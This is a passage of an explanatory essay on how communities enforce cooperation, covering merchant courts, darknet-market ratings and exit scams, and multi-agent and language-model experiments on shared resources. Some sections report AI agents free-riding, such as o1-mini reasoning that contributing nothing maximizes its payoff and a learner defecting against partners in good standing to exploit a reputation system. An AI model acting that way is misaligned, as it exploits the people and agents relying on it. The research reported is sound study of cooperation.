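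The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he refused, the club announced his refusal to its members and to diamond exchanges in other countries, which could end his career. Secrecy gave the loser a reason to pay, because paying protected his good name. If the club had published every ruling, he would have had less reputation left to protect.

Ordinary courts were a poor substitute for arbitration. They were slow, and a dealer who had bought stones on credit could go bankrupt while waiting for payment. Judges also had trouble estimating the profits a dealer had lost from a breach, while arbitrators who traded diamonds could draw on their own experience. Still, the dealers were not entirely outside the law, since a New York court could enforce an arbitrator's award.

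### Cooperation among strangers

The Maghribis and the diamond dealers could find out who had cheated. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved that cooperation can survive even if people know only what has happened to them. In his model, members of a community meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma without recognizing one another. Each cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against everyone. Those partners do the same, so defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it, which gives a sufficiently patient player a reason not to defect first.

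The difficult step is to explain why a victim of defection would start defecting against others. By continuing to cooperate, the victim could slow the spread of defection and have more rounds with cooperative partners. Kandori therefore assumed that a player who cooperates with a defector loses enough to make defecting the better choice. Two years later, Glenn Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without this assumption.

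The threat works only because it is indiscriminate, which also makes it dangerous. Suppose one of 100 traders defects by mistake and both traders in that deal then defect forever. After two rounds about four traders are defecting, after six rounds about half are, and after eight rounds more than 90 are. If each trader makes a mistake once in a thousand deals, the community will cooperate for about ten rounds on average before the first mistake, then take almost as long to collapse.

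Ellison showed that players can limit the damage if they all see the same random signal, such as a number drawn each round, and agree to forgive all past defections whenever it exceeds a certain level. He then showed that players can manage without the signal, and that his strategies can still work when players occasionally make mistakes. But these strategies require close coordination, and people may not discover them on their own. When experimenters had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with random partners, no cooperative norm emerged, whereas fixed pairs learned to cooperate.

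Most trades are also more complicated than a prisoner's dilemma, and a victim may have no reason to treat the next partner badly. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, extend contagion to a wide range of such games by adding an initial phase in which members of one side of the market build trust by behaving well, even though each could gain immediately by cheating.

Kandori's other main result requires more information but doesn't require punishing everyone. Suppose each member carries a label, such as a license or a record of good standing, which changes in a known way when the member cheats. The others can then punish only the cheat and continue to cooperate among themselves, provided someone keeps the labels accurate.

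### Private judges who keep records

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modeled a private judge on the merchant courts of medieval Europe, particularly those at the Champagne fairs in France. The judge only hears complaints, awards damages and keeps a list of people who have not paid them. He cannot seize property or imprison anyone.

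Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Traders who have paid can complain if the other trader cheats, which gives traders a reason to buy the information instead of relying on others to do so. If the judge orders a cheat to pay, the cheat can ignore the order, but future partners will learn of it and refuse to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, cooperation earns 1 each and cheating a cooperator earns 2. With a fee of 0.1, a trader in good standing earns 0.9 per round. At δ = 0.9, future good standing is worth 0.9 × 0.9/0.1 = 8.1. Damages of at least 1 remove the gain from cheating, and a cheat will pay any amount up to 8.1 to stay in good standing. The damages must also exceed the cost of a hearing, or victims won't complain.

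If the judge sets damages at 2, a trader who cheats by mistake pays 2 and returns to normal business. In Kandori's contagion model, the same mistake would destroy cooperation across the market. The judge also lets traders deal with strangers, because nobody needs to remember what thousands of people have done.

But the judge can also cheat. He might demand a bribe to keep an honest trader off the list or accept one to leave a dishonest trader off it. Without a higher authority, he has a reason to be honest only if he would lose more in future fees than he could gain in bribes. According to Milgrom and colleagues, merchants turned to state courts once these became available, partly because reliable information about traders was expensive to collect. Online ratings have since made this information much cheaper to collect.

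### Ratings and gossip in illegal markets

People who sell drugs or stolen data online and their customers cannot sue each other, yet their markets look much like ordinary shopping sites. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes how Agora, which opened in late 2013, held a buyer's bitcoins in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery. Agora paid the seller after several weeks if the buyer did nothing, and offered mediation if the buyer contested the sale.

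Buyers also rated sellers. A 2017 study by Wojtek Przepiorka and colleagues, summarized by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, found that sellers with better ratings charged more and sold their goods faster. These sellers may also have had better goods. A stronger test of whether ratings mattered came in March 2015, when Evolution, one of the two largest markets, suddenly disappeared and its sellers had to start again elsewhere without their ratings.

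Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found that the prices of sellers who moved fell by up to 9% on average, and that prices and ratings recovered after about three months. They estimate that a good seller earned $1,650 more per week once buyers could identify them. Losing an established name was therefore costly, but a seller who cheats and returns under a new one bears that cost for only a few months.

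Ratings can be slow to reveal that a trusted seller has started cheating. If 990 of a seller's 1,000 ratings are positive and 20 more buyers then report that nothing arrived, the share of positive ratings falls only from 99% to about 97%. In a discussion thread, readers can see the 20 complaints together and ask whether the packages were merely late.

Macanovic, Przepiorka and Buskens (2026), in *Governing the Agora*, combined transaction records and reputation scores from two large illegal markets with the text of forum discussions to examine how the community and the rating system each responded to the same sellers. They found that traders and administrators relied on discussion even though standardized scores were available, and that discussion resolved suspicions of fraud by reputable sellers faster than the scores did.

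The finding contradicts the view that ratings make gossip unnecessary, but it does not show that gossip can govern a market on its own, because administrators, who had powers that ordinary traders lacked, took part in the discussions. Abūn's case also shows that a faster verdict is not necessarily correct.

Someone also has to take the trouble to warn others. Macanovic's earlier dissertation, *Trust in the Shadows* (2024), found that traders know one another's reputations partly because people care about others. Purely self-interested agents might give fewer warnings.

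False ratings may do less damage than one would expect. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) used an online experiment to look for ways to make illicit markets less efficient. Attacking sellers' ratings did not work. Disrupting some deliveries did, although it also helped one seller dominate the market. Buyers may have recognized the false ratings or had other ways to choose a seller, so the result does not prove that ratings are hard to corrupt.

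### Cheating everyone at once

A good reputation deters cheating only while its owner wants to keep it. *Dealing with Uncertainty* notes that sellers could decline escrow and ask for payment before shipping. Suppose such a seller receives 20 orders a week at $100 each and spends $60 to fill each one, for a profit of $800. If the seller ships nothing, the week's profit is $2,000, which is $1,200 more than from filling the orders, but everyone will find out and the seller will never trade again.

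With a weekly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the seller's future profits are worth 800 × 0.9/0.1 = $7,200, so the seller does better to stay honest. But δ might fall if the seller decides to retire or hears that the police are about to close the market. Once it drops below 0.6, future profits are worth less than $1,200, and the seller does better to take the money and leave.

The seller can also make the final week more profitable. Suppose a sale at $60 attracts 150 orders. Filling them would earn nothing, but keeping the payments without filling them earns $9,000. That is a gain of $8,200 over an ordinary week, which is more than the $7,200 the seller would lose, even with δ at 0.9. The seller's good record makes this fraud possible, because buyers would not have trusted an unknown seller with so much money. Traders who judge sellers only by their records will not anticipate it.

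A faster warning can help if it reaches buyers while orders are still coming in, but a limit on unfilled orders helps even without one. With a limit of 20, the seller can gain at most $1,200. A cap on a Manifold creator's position similarly limits the gain from a false resolution. With escrow, a seller who ships nothing receives nothing if buyers contest the sale in time.

However, escrow lets the platform commit the same fraud. Suppose a market handles $1 million of sales a week, keeps 4% as commission and holds three weeks of payments. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each week, its future commissions are worth 40,000 × 0.98/0.02 = $1.96 million, but its operators can steal $3 million today. When Evolution disappeared, its operators took the money that buyers had put in escrow to protect themselves from dishonest sellers.

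### When custom is better than design

All these traders needed rules defining cheating and a way to punish it. Zdybel's *Customary rules versus designed rules* compares rules that grow out of repeated dealings with rules that a third party announces. In the model, people do not know one another's preferences. They learn what others will accept by trying something, such as cooperating first or punishing an act that nobody has punished before, and watching the response.

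Each added distinction in a rule requires more of this trial and error. A rule that depends on three yes-or-no facts covers eight cases, and some may arise too rarely for anyone to learn what others expect. Customs therefore tend to form around practices that people can easily observe and copy. Maghribi merchants could learn from a letter that an agent had kept someone's money, and diamond dealers knew that a deal was binding once they had shaken hands on it.

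Custom has another advantage when the parties know best what they need. People can refuse a new practice that makes them worse off, so it is harder for one group to turn the rules to its own benefit. But this also lets a few people block a change that would hurt them, even if it would create large gains overall.

A designer can announce a complicated rule all at once, and people can follow it without having to learn each part by experience. But Zdybel argues that people cannot reject one part without undermining the rest, so a designed rule may survive even if it contains mistakes or favors whoever wrote it. Design is most useful when the right answer depends on many details, such as how much a dealer owes for delivering stones late after prices have changed.

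Designers do not have to settle every such case in advance. *The Past, Present and Future of Polycentric Legal Order* (Murtazashvili, Palida and Madison, 2026) contrasts medieval merchant courts, which interpreted flexible norms, with blockchain systems, which write rules into software and enforce them automatically. Software can release a payment when a package arrives, but somebody still has to inspect the diamond inside if the buyer complains that it is worse than the seller promised.

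## Learning agents that come to punish norm-breakers

Farmers and merchants already knew how to blame and avoid people when they began sharing a canal or joined a trading network. Researchers have also looked for norms among artificial agents that start with no knowledge, even of how to move. These agents are trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs act in the same environment and each adjusts its behavior based on the rewards it receives. An agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. These choices are random at first. Training then makes an action more likely in similar situations if it brought more reward than expected, and less likely if it brought less.

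Selfish learners in a social dilemma usually learn to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating earns 2q − 1 on average and defecting earns 2q, so defecting earns 1 more in the current round, and training reinforces it. An agent might do better over many rounds by cooperating only with cooperators, but it would have to discover that strategy by chance while its partner was also learning. The pricing algorithms that learned to punish undercutting show that this can happen. But *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which selfish learners did not cooperate until researchers modified them.

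### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, modified their agents to learn what their group punishes and then join in punishing it. Agents can "zap" one another at short range, which freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. If the target is zapped again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

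All sanctions are public. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent learns what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. Not zapping counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to gossip, or to a shared database in which self-driving cars log every honk.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a second neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would zap the agent in view. One image is enough because an agent's color reflects its recent behavior. Agents take on the color of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and eating can turn them grey, so a grey agent has probably been eating without working.

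The agent then receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier estimates at least a 50% chance of disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when the estimate is lower. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. The rest of the agent's reward comes from the game, including what it eats and what it loses when others zap it.

This can turn a slight pattern into a norm. Suppose half the agents are grey and, by chance, agents zap grey ones at 6% of opportunities and the rest at 3%. Training gives zaps and unused opportunities equal total weight, so the classifier predicts about 0.58 for a grey agent and 0.40 for any other. Agents now get a bonus for zapping grey agents and a penalty for zapping others. The gap between the two zapping rates widens, and agents learn that they can avoid zaps by working.

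Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In one, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each color grows faster the more of the field it fills. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. The group gains by settling on one color, but every agent would rather eat than plant. In the other game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if agents clean a river some distance away. In this version, the river has two kinds of pollution, and apples do not grow at all if agents clean both equally.

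The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm and could also zap, but received no bonus or penalty for following the group. Groups with the new design earned more on average in both the berry game (20 runs) and the river game (10 runs), even after subtracting losses from punishment and leaving out the bonus. In the berry game, the leading color filled more than half the field on average. Agents without a norm also zap one another, for example to drive a rival away from food. Agents with the new design zapped about as often as the comparison agents in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the improvement came from a change in whom they zapped.

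Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and punishment then kept the field blue. A red berry is worth 2 to half the agents and 1 to the rest, while a blue one is worth 1 to everyone, so a blue field loses a third of the value per berry on average. Its berries still grow faster, as they do in any single-color field. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

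The norms were also fragile. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let learning continue in the river game, the group's reward rose early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that once nobody commits an offense, the classifier gets no new examples of others punishing it and may stop predicting that they would. In another variant, agents learned only from the sanctions they had seen themselves. Those groups did better than the comparison agents but worse than groups with a public record.

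### What the bonus assumes

The designers rewarded the agents for punishing, so the agents did not have to discover that it was in their interest. This reward removes second-order free riding. The designers also made offenders easy to recognize and told every agent which events counted as sanctions. They did not specify which color or kind of pollution to favor, and they did not reward obedience, so the agents had to learn both. The agents learned to obey because zaps from the others penalized them.

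The bonus can be small. With the bonus and the penalty both set to 0.9, less than the value of one apple, groups earned slightly less than before but still more than the comparison agents. Someone still has to install the bonus, though, and a self-interested owner has a reason to remove it, because an agent that leaves the zapping to others has more time to eat.

An experiment from 2019 suggests that competition could remove such motives. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, Jane Wang and co-authors used simulated evolution to adjust how altruistic the agents in Clean Up were. Altruistic motives did not evolve when an agent's success depended only on its own reward, but they could when the success of group members was linked. A motive to punish may evolve differently, but agents on an open platform, each working for a different owner, resemble the case in which altruism did not evolve.

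### A pointless taboo that helped

Punishing norm-breakers also takes skill. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (January 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents learned to enforce a useful rule better when they also had a useless one.

Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, searched for berries of 24 colors. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one color was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which color was poisonous.

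Each population trained with no taboos, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, or with taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change color, but it could not see the change itself. When one agent zapped another, the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

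Each justified punishment therefore reduced the group's total by 20 points. Poison lowers the value of every later berry by 3 points, so a punishment produces a net gain for the group once it saves an agent from eating about seven berries at the reduced value.

Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with a taboo on it did, and eventually earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The extra taboo helped further, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues split training into ten stages and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. The populations with two earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Late in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice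 as many of the berries around them were taboo.

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of a second taboo to practice. Punishing is a general skill, because an agent chases and zaps offenders in the same way whichever taboo they broke, whereas obeying requires learning to recognize each forbidden berry. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, offenders can more easily connect the penalty with the berry they have just eaten.

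The order in which the agents learned fits this account. They first stopped zapping the innocent, then became better at zapping offenders, and finally began to avoid taboo berries. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and not statistically significant.

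Populations that punish a lot may differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested agents alone. They switched off learning and put each agent in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to zap an offender and more likely to leave the poisonous berry alone than agents trained with one. The populations differed only in their rules, so the extra taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that it did so by giving agents more practice at punishing is less direct. A stricter test would give populations with one taboo as many offenders to punish as populations with two.

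An older simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others suggests a different benefit of pointless rules, which helped group members judge more accurately whether the group enforced its rules at all. This could matter even to agents that already know how to punish, such as a language model that can file a complaint without practice.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, gave their agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve. Without that reward, an agent would lose 20 points, the value of five berries, each time it punished another.

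### Keeping up with the group

Hughes and colleagues' 2025 model does not pay agents to punish. It gives them a motive to protect their reputation, and it is unusual in this line of work because the researchers also tested people in the same game. Five players share the ordinary version of Clean Up, with one kind of pollution. An agent's total reward is

r = r_e − α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

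where r_e is the reward from the game, mostly apples, c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The parameter α is about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so falling behind the average costs 15 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount.

The formula only penalizes agents for differing from the average amount of cleaning, so if nobody cleans, nobody loses anything. If one agent happens to clean 5 units, the average rises to 1, and the cleaner loses 0.72 while each of the others loses 2.7. The others can reduce their losses by cleaning too, and the group may then discover that a clean river produces more apples.

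By the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that the motive mainly helps a group discover cleaning. But an incentive can be strong even when the penalties incurred are small. In the fishing experiments, groups that had agreed on fines rarely had to use them. Similarly, an agent in the cleaning experiment that stopped cleaning would still lose 2.7 for each unit it fell behind.

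In groups of five, 120 people played the game. In one condition, each player had a distinct color and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players looked alike and each person could see only their own recent cleaning. People cleaned significantly more and earned more when others could identify them, and the agents showed the same difference.

The human result is better evidence that reputation matters than the agents' matching result, because the researchers made the agents anonymous by corrupting the information about who had cleaned how much, which the reputation motive needs to work. Still, the human result cannot show whether people responded to being recognizable or to the figures on the screen, and Hughes and colleagues do not claim that people cooperate for the reason in their formula.

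They also let the agents learn how to share the work. Both people and agents took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, which is a reliable cue for someone else to start cleaning. But five agents exploring at random will almost never keep to five separate patches long enough to discover that territories work. The focal point, in Schelling's sense, may therefore be the solution that learners find first.

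The model still requires every agent to know from the start that the norm is to clean, so the agents learn only to follow it.

### Reputation without an added motive

In May 2026, Lin, Poupart and colleagues removed the added motive altogether in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a study of indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others. In each round of their game, a donor and a recipient are chosen at random. The donor chooses a gift a between 0 and 1, which lowers the donor's payoff by c·a and raises the recipient's by b·a, with b larger than c. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor for future partners to see.

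A selfish agent should give only if the gift improves its rating enough to bring in larger gifts later. With one rating and one later donor, its payoff is

−c·a + b·π(φ(a))

where φ(a) is the rating it receives for giving a, and π is how much the later donor gives to someone with that rating. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3. If giving 0.1 more raises the rating by 0.05, and that raises the later gift by 0.04, the agent pays 0.1 and gets back 0.12, so it should give more.

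In a larger group, an action can affect an agent's reward through many chains of reactions. A gift, for example, changes the giver's rating, which changes how others treat the giver, which changes the ratings they receive. Standard learning methods use only the reward that eventually arrives, which makes it hard to tell which action produced it. Lin and colleagues' agent instead builds a model of each other agent from that agent's public behavior. It then calculates the reciprocity gradient, the derivative that measures how a slightly larger gift, or a slightly better rating of someone else, would change its own reward through all these reactions.

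In the main test, the agent met one partner that always defected and one that gave more when both its own rating and its partner's were high. The agent had to learn both whom to give to and how to rate. It reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. The standard methods all learned to ignore the ratings, and the two that the researchers examined most closely, including one designed to reward agents for a good reputation, gave almost nothing.

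When each donor met each recipient only once, so that a partner could not repay the agent directly, the agent's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still based its gifts on reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating. In that setting, self-interest was enough to make the agent respond to ratings but not supply useful ones. Warnings in online drug markets also seem to depend partly on concern for others.

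A learner that only maximizes its payoff will also exploit gaps in a reputation system. Lin and colleagues placed such a learner in a prisoner's dilemma with two partners that followed Stern Judging, a rule under which it is good to help those in good standing and to refuse those in bad standing. The learner came to discriminate between partners, but it also defected against some in good standing to get the higher payoff.

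Only one agent was learning in these tests. The others followed fixed rules, so the norm existed before the learner arrived. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and others in which every agent was learning, and cooperation emerged only when the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners a bonus. The tests of the reciprocity gradient are therefore good evidence that a selfish newcomer can learn to profit from an existing norm, but not that a group of newcomers would create one.

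### Contracts between learners

Selfish learners can also cooperate if they can make binding agreements. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), agents can voluntarily agree to transfer reward to one another under conditions fixed in advance. The agents have no built-in motive to conform or to protect their reputation.

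Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma above sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to pay the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 0.5 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0.5 instead of −1, which is more than the 0 from also defecting. Cooperation is therefore each player's best choice whatever the other does. Both should sign, since without the contract they would both defect and earn 0.

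Haupt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents observe the whole environment and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward) maximizes the group's total welfare. When agents see only part of the environment, a wider choice of contracts still leads to higher total welfare.

This is a stronger guarantee than a learned norm offers. The agents that punished one another into growing blue berries had a stable but wasteful arrangement, and under the theorem's conditions no such arrangement is an equilibrium. However, agents still have to find the equilibrium by trial and error, and they cannot judge a contract until they have some idea of how everyone would behave under it. Haupt and colleagues therefore developed a training method to help agents explore contracts, and tested it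 in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a common-pool resource.

The best total outcome may not be fair. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, one agent proposes the contract and can keep the gains from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a clause requiring the other player to pay it 0.9 for signing. The other player would still accept, because 0.1 is better than nothing, and the proposer would earn 1.9. A norm of equal contributions, like the one built into Hughes and colleagues' formula, divides the work more evenly.

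The researchers also wrote the possible contracts by hand, so they decided in advance what an agent could be paid or charged for. A contract that pays for cleaning a river is easy to write when a program counts every piece of pollution and transfers the reward automatically. Neither step takes any effort in a simulation, and no agent can refuse to pay.

Outside a simulation, a platform hosting other people's agents can't use Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus, because the bonus requires control over how every agent learns. The platform can still enforce a contract if it can verify what the agents did and holds deposits from them.

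## Language-model agents sharing a resource

Agents built on language models start with far more knowledge than the learners in Clean Up, since their training text includes many accounts of overfishing and of people agreeing to stop. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of such agents would limit what they took from a shared resource when each could gain by taking more.

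In its main scenario, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what each agent took. They can talk freely before the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton maximum. The simulation lasts twelve months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. The instructions encourage neither greed nor restraint. Agents cannot fine or exclude one another, so criticism is their only sanction.

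### How much can each agent take?

If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. If they all catch as much as they can in the first month, they get only 20 tons each.

A small excess can ruin the lake if nobody reacts. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons one month while the others take 10. The remaining 40 tons grow back to 80. If everyone then takes 10 tons a month, the lake starts the third month with 60 tons and the fourth with 20, and the agents empty it. They can prevent this by cutting their catch to 6 tons each in the second month, which leaves 50. The agent that overfished still ends up 6 tons ahead, because it took 10 extra and gave up 4, while each of the others loses 4.

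An agent can also end the fishery by catching everything the others leave, which is 60 tons if the other four take 10 each. An agent that knew the simulation would stop after twelve months would gain by doing this from the eighth month on, when it could catch at most 50 more tons through restraint. In a fishery with no fixed end, taking everything brings no gain if the discount factor is at least 5/6.

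### Which models preserved the resource?

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues also tested two scenarios with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, eight never preserved a resource for the full twelve months. The best model, GPT-4o, did so in 8 of 15 runs.

Many of these failures seem to have been mistakes rather than calculated selfishness. When asked individually how much to harvest, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on these questions also preserved the resource for longer.

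*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake in every run, while the smaller or older models emptied it within about two months. GPT-4-turbo agents caught the full 120 tons each. GPT-4o agents caught only about 71, so they protected the lake but wasted much of its yield.

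Two later models, GPT-5 and o3, also did well in a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, and GPT-5 and o3 preserved it in every run without being able to talk. However, this game made restraint easier, because an agent earned a third of whatever it took plus a quarter of whatever everyone left in the pool. An agent that took another $3 therefore earned $1 but lost 75 cents, a net gain of only 25 cents.

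Restraint was harder to sustain when the resource could not meet everyone's needs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve. Each was told to keep its own electricity running, and they could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no greater than the most it could replenish, but drew it down when demand was higher, which left them with less electricity later.

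Self-interest alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve. The models acted as if they discounted later rounds much more heavily.

### What talking adds

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussions for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10% of runs. Overuse rose by 22%. In most of the original conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount.

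GPT-4-turbo also sorted the agents' remarks by type. On average, 54% were negotiation, 45% shared information, and 1% fell into a category that covered both punishment and excuses. Talk therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting agents agree on a limit, with little blame for those who exceeded it. The groups in Ostrom and colleagues' laboratory likewise gained a lot from discussion before they had any fines.

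Agents can sometimes settle on how much each will take without communicating. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting agents to reason in GovSim without messages. The total gain was 207 when each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that prediction, and 400 when each worked out a fair division from the situation they could all see. Copies of one model tend to find the same division because they reason alike, but agents that run on different models may not.

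### "What if everyone did this?"

People often judge an action by imagining that everyone did the same, which philosophers call universalization. To prompt this reasoning, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average.

Curvo and colleagues found the same effect in the fishery. They also tried a mathematically equivalent scenario in which housemates must remove trash at their own expense before the house becomes unlivable. The table shows how many of the twelve months each group lasted on average.

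| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the added sentence | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

The added sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit as well as a moral question, so the lake may have survived because they no longer had to calculate the limit, not because they reasoned morally. GPT-4o's agents, which had been too cautious, raised their catch from about 71 to 116 tons each, as expected if they were using the limit. A better test would give some agents only the limit and others only the question.

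The trash results suggest that the story in which a problem is presented also affects how agents behave. Agents in the shared house sometimes discussed taking turns, but agents at the lake never did. Curvo and colleagues think the models may have picked up this habit from texts about household chores. If so, a model may cooperate in a situation that resembles a familiar one but fail to cooperate in another with the same incentives.

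### Learning one action for everyone

A designer can also build universalization into the way agents learn. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. An ordinary agent updates the table after every action, but a Kant-Q agent updates it only when all the agents have chosen the same action. It therefore learns what happens if everyone takes 20 tons, rather than if it alone does.

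In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, the agent therefore compares 1 for mutual cooperation with 0 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that if all agents face the same choices and payoffs, and keep trying every common action, their tables converge to the same values. These values identify the policy that gives each agent the highest payoff when everyone follows it.

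A later test of the method used simple learners instead of language models in a version of the GovSim fishery. Kant-Q agents learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake and caught 120 tons each over the year. This also worked for groups of up to 200, with a proportionally larger lake. Ordinary Q-learners in a group of five asked for about 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. Learners that received the group's average reward averaged 113 tons each at their best setting, but some caught much more than others.

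Kant-Q succeeded only when the agents explored together, using a shared random seed that made them all try the same catch at every step. If five agents each explore independently half the time and have eight catches to choose from, the chance that they all try a particular catch that none of them yet favors is (1/16)⁵ at a given step, or about one in a million. Training lasted a million steps, so they learned very little, and their lake lasted 5.4 months on average.

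The agents also cannot detect or punish a defector. Once they have learned to take 10 tons each, an outsider could join four of them and take the remaining 60 tons. The method therefore suits copies of an agent that all belong to one owner. If the agents on a platform have different owners, each owner could gain by replacing its Kant-Q agent with a greedy one.

### Reasoning models that contributed less

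To deal with such free riders, agents may have to pay for rewards or punishments. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents this option in 15-round games with seven players each. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that group's members. If all seven agents joined the same group, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

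Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in a similar earlier experiment. The other three conventional models contributed about 14 or 15. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens, o1-preview averaged 9.2, and o3-mini averaged between 9.3 and 12.6, depending on how much reasoning the researchers requested. In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, although the prompt had not given it that goal.

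In a group without sanctions, o1-mini was right about its payoff, because labels changed every round and no one could reward it personally for contributing. A model that calculates more carefully is more likely to notice this. In a fishery, where overuse destroys future catches, the same care may lead it to show restraint.

This may be why later results show no general conflict between reasoning and cooperation. Borah's o3 agents preserved their pool in every run when they had equal power, but o4-mini agents did so in only two of five. Even in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more, though the highest reasoning setting had only one run.

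People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. None of the conventional models' agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so their groups did not test whether rewards would be enough to stop a determined free rider.

### Laws that agents write themselves

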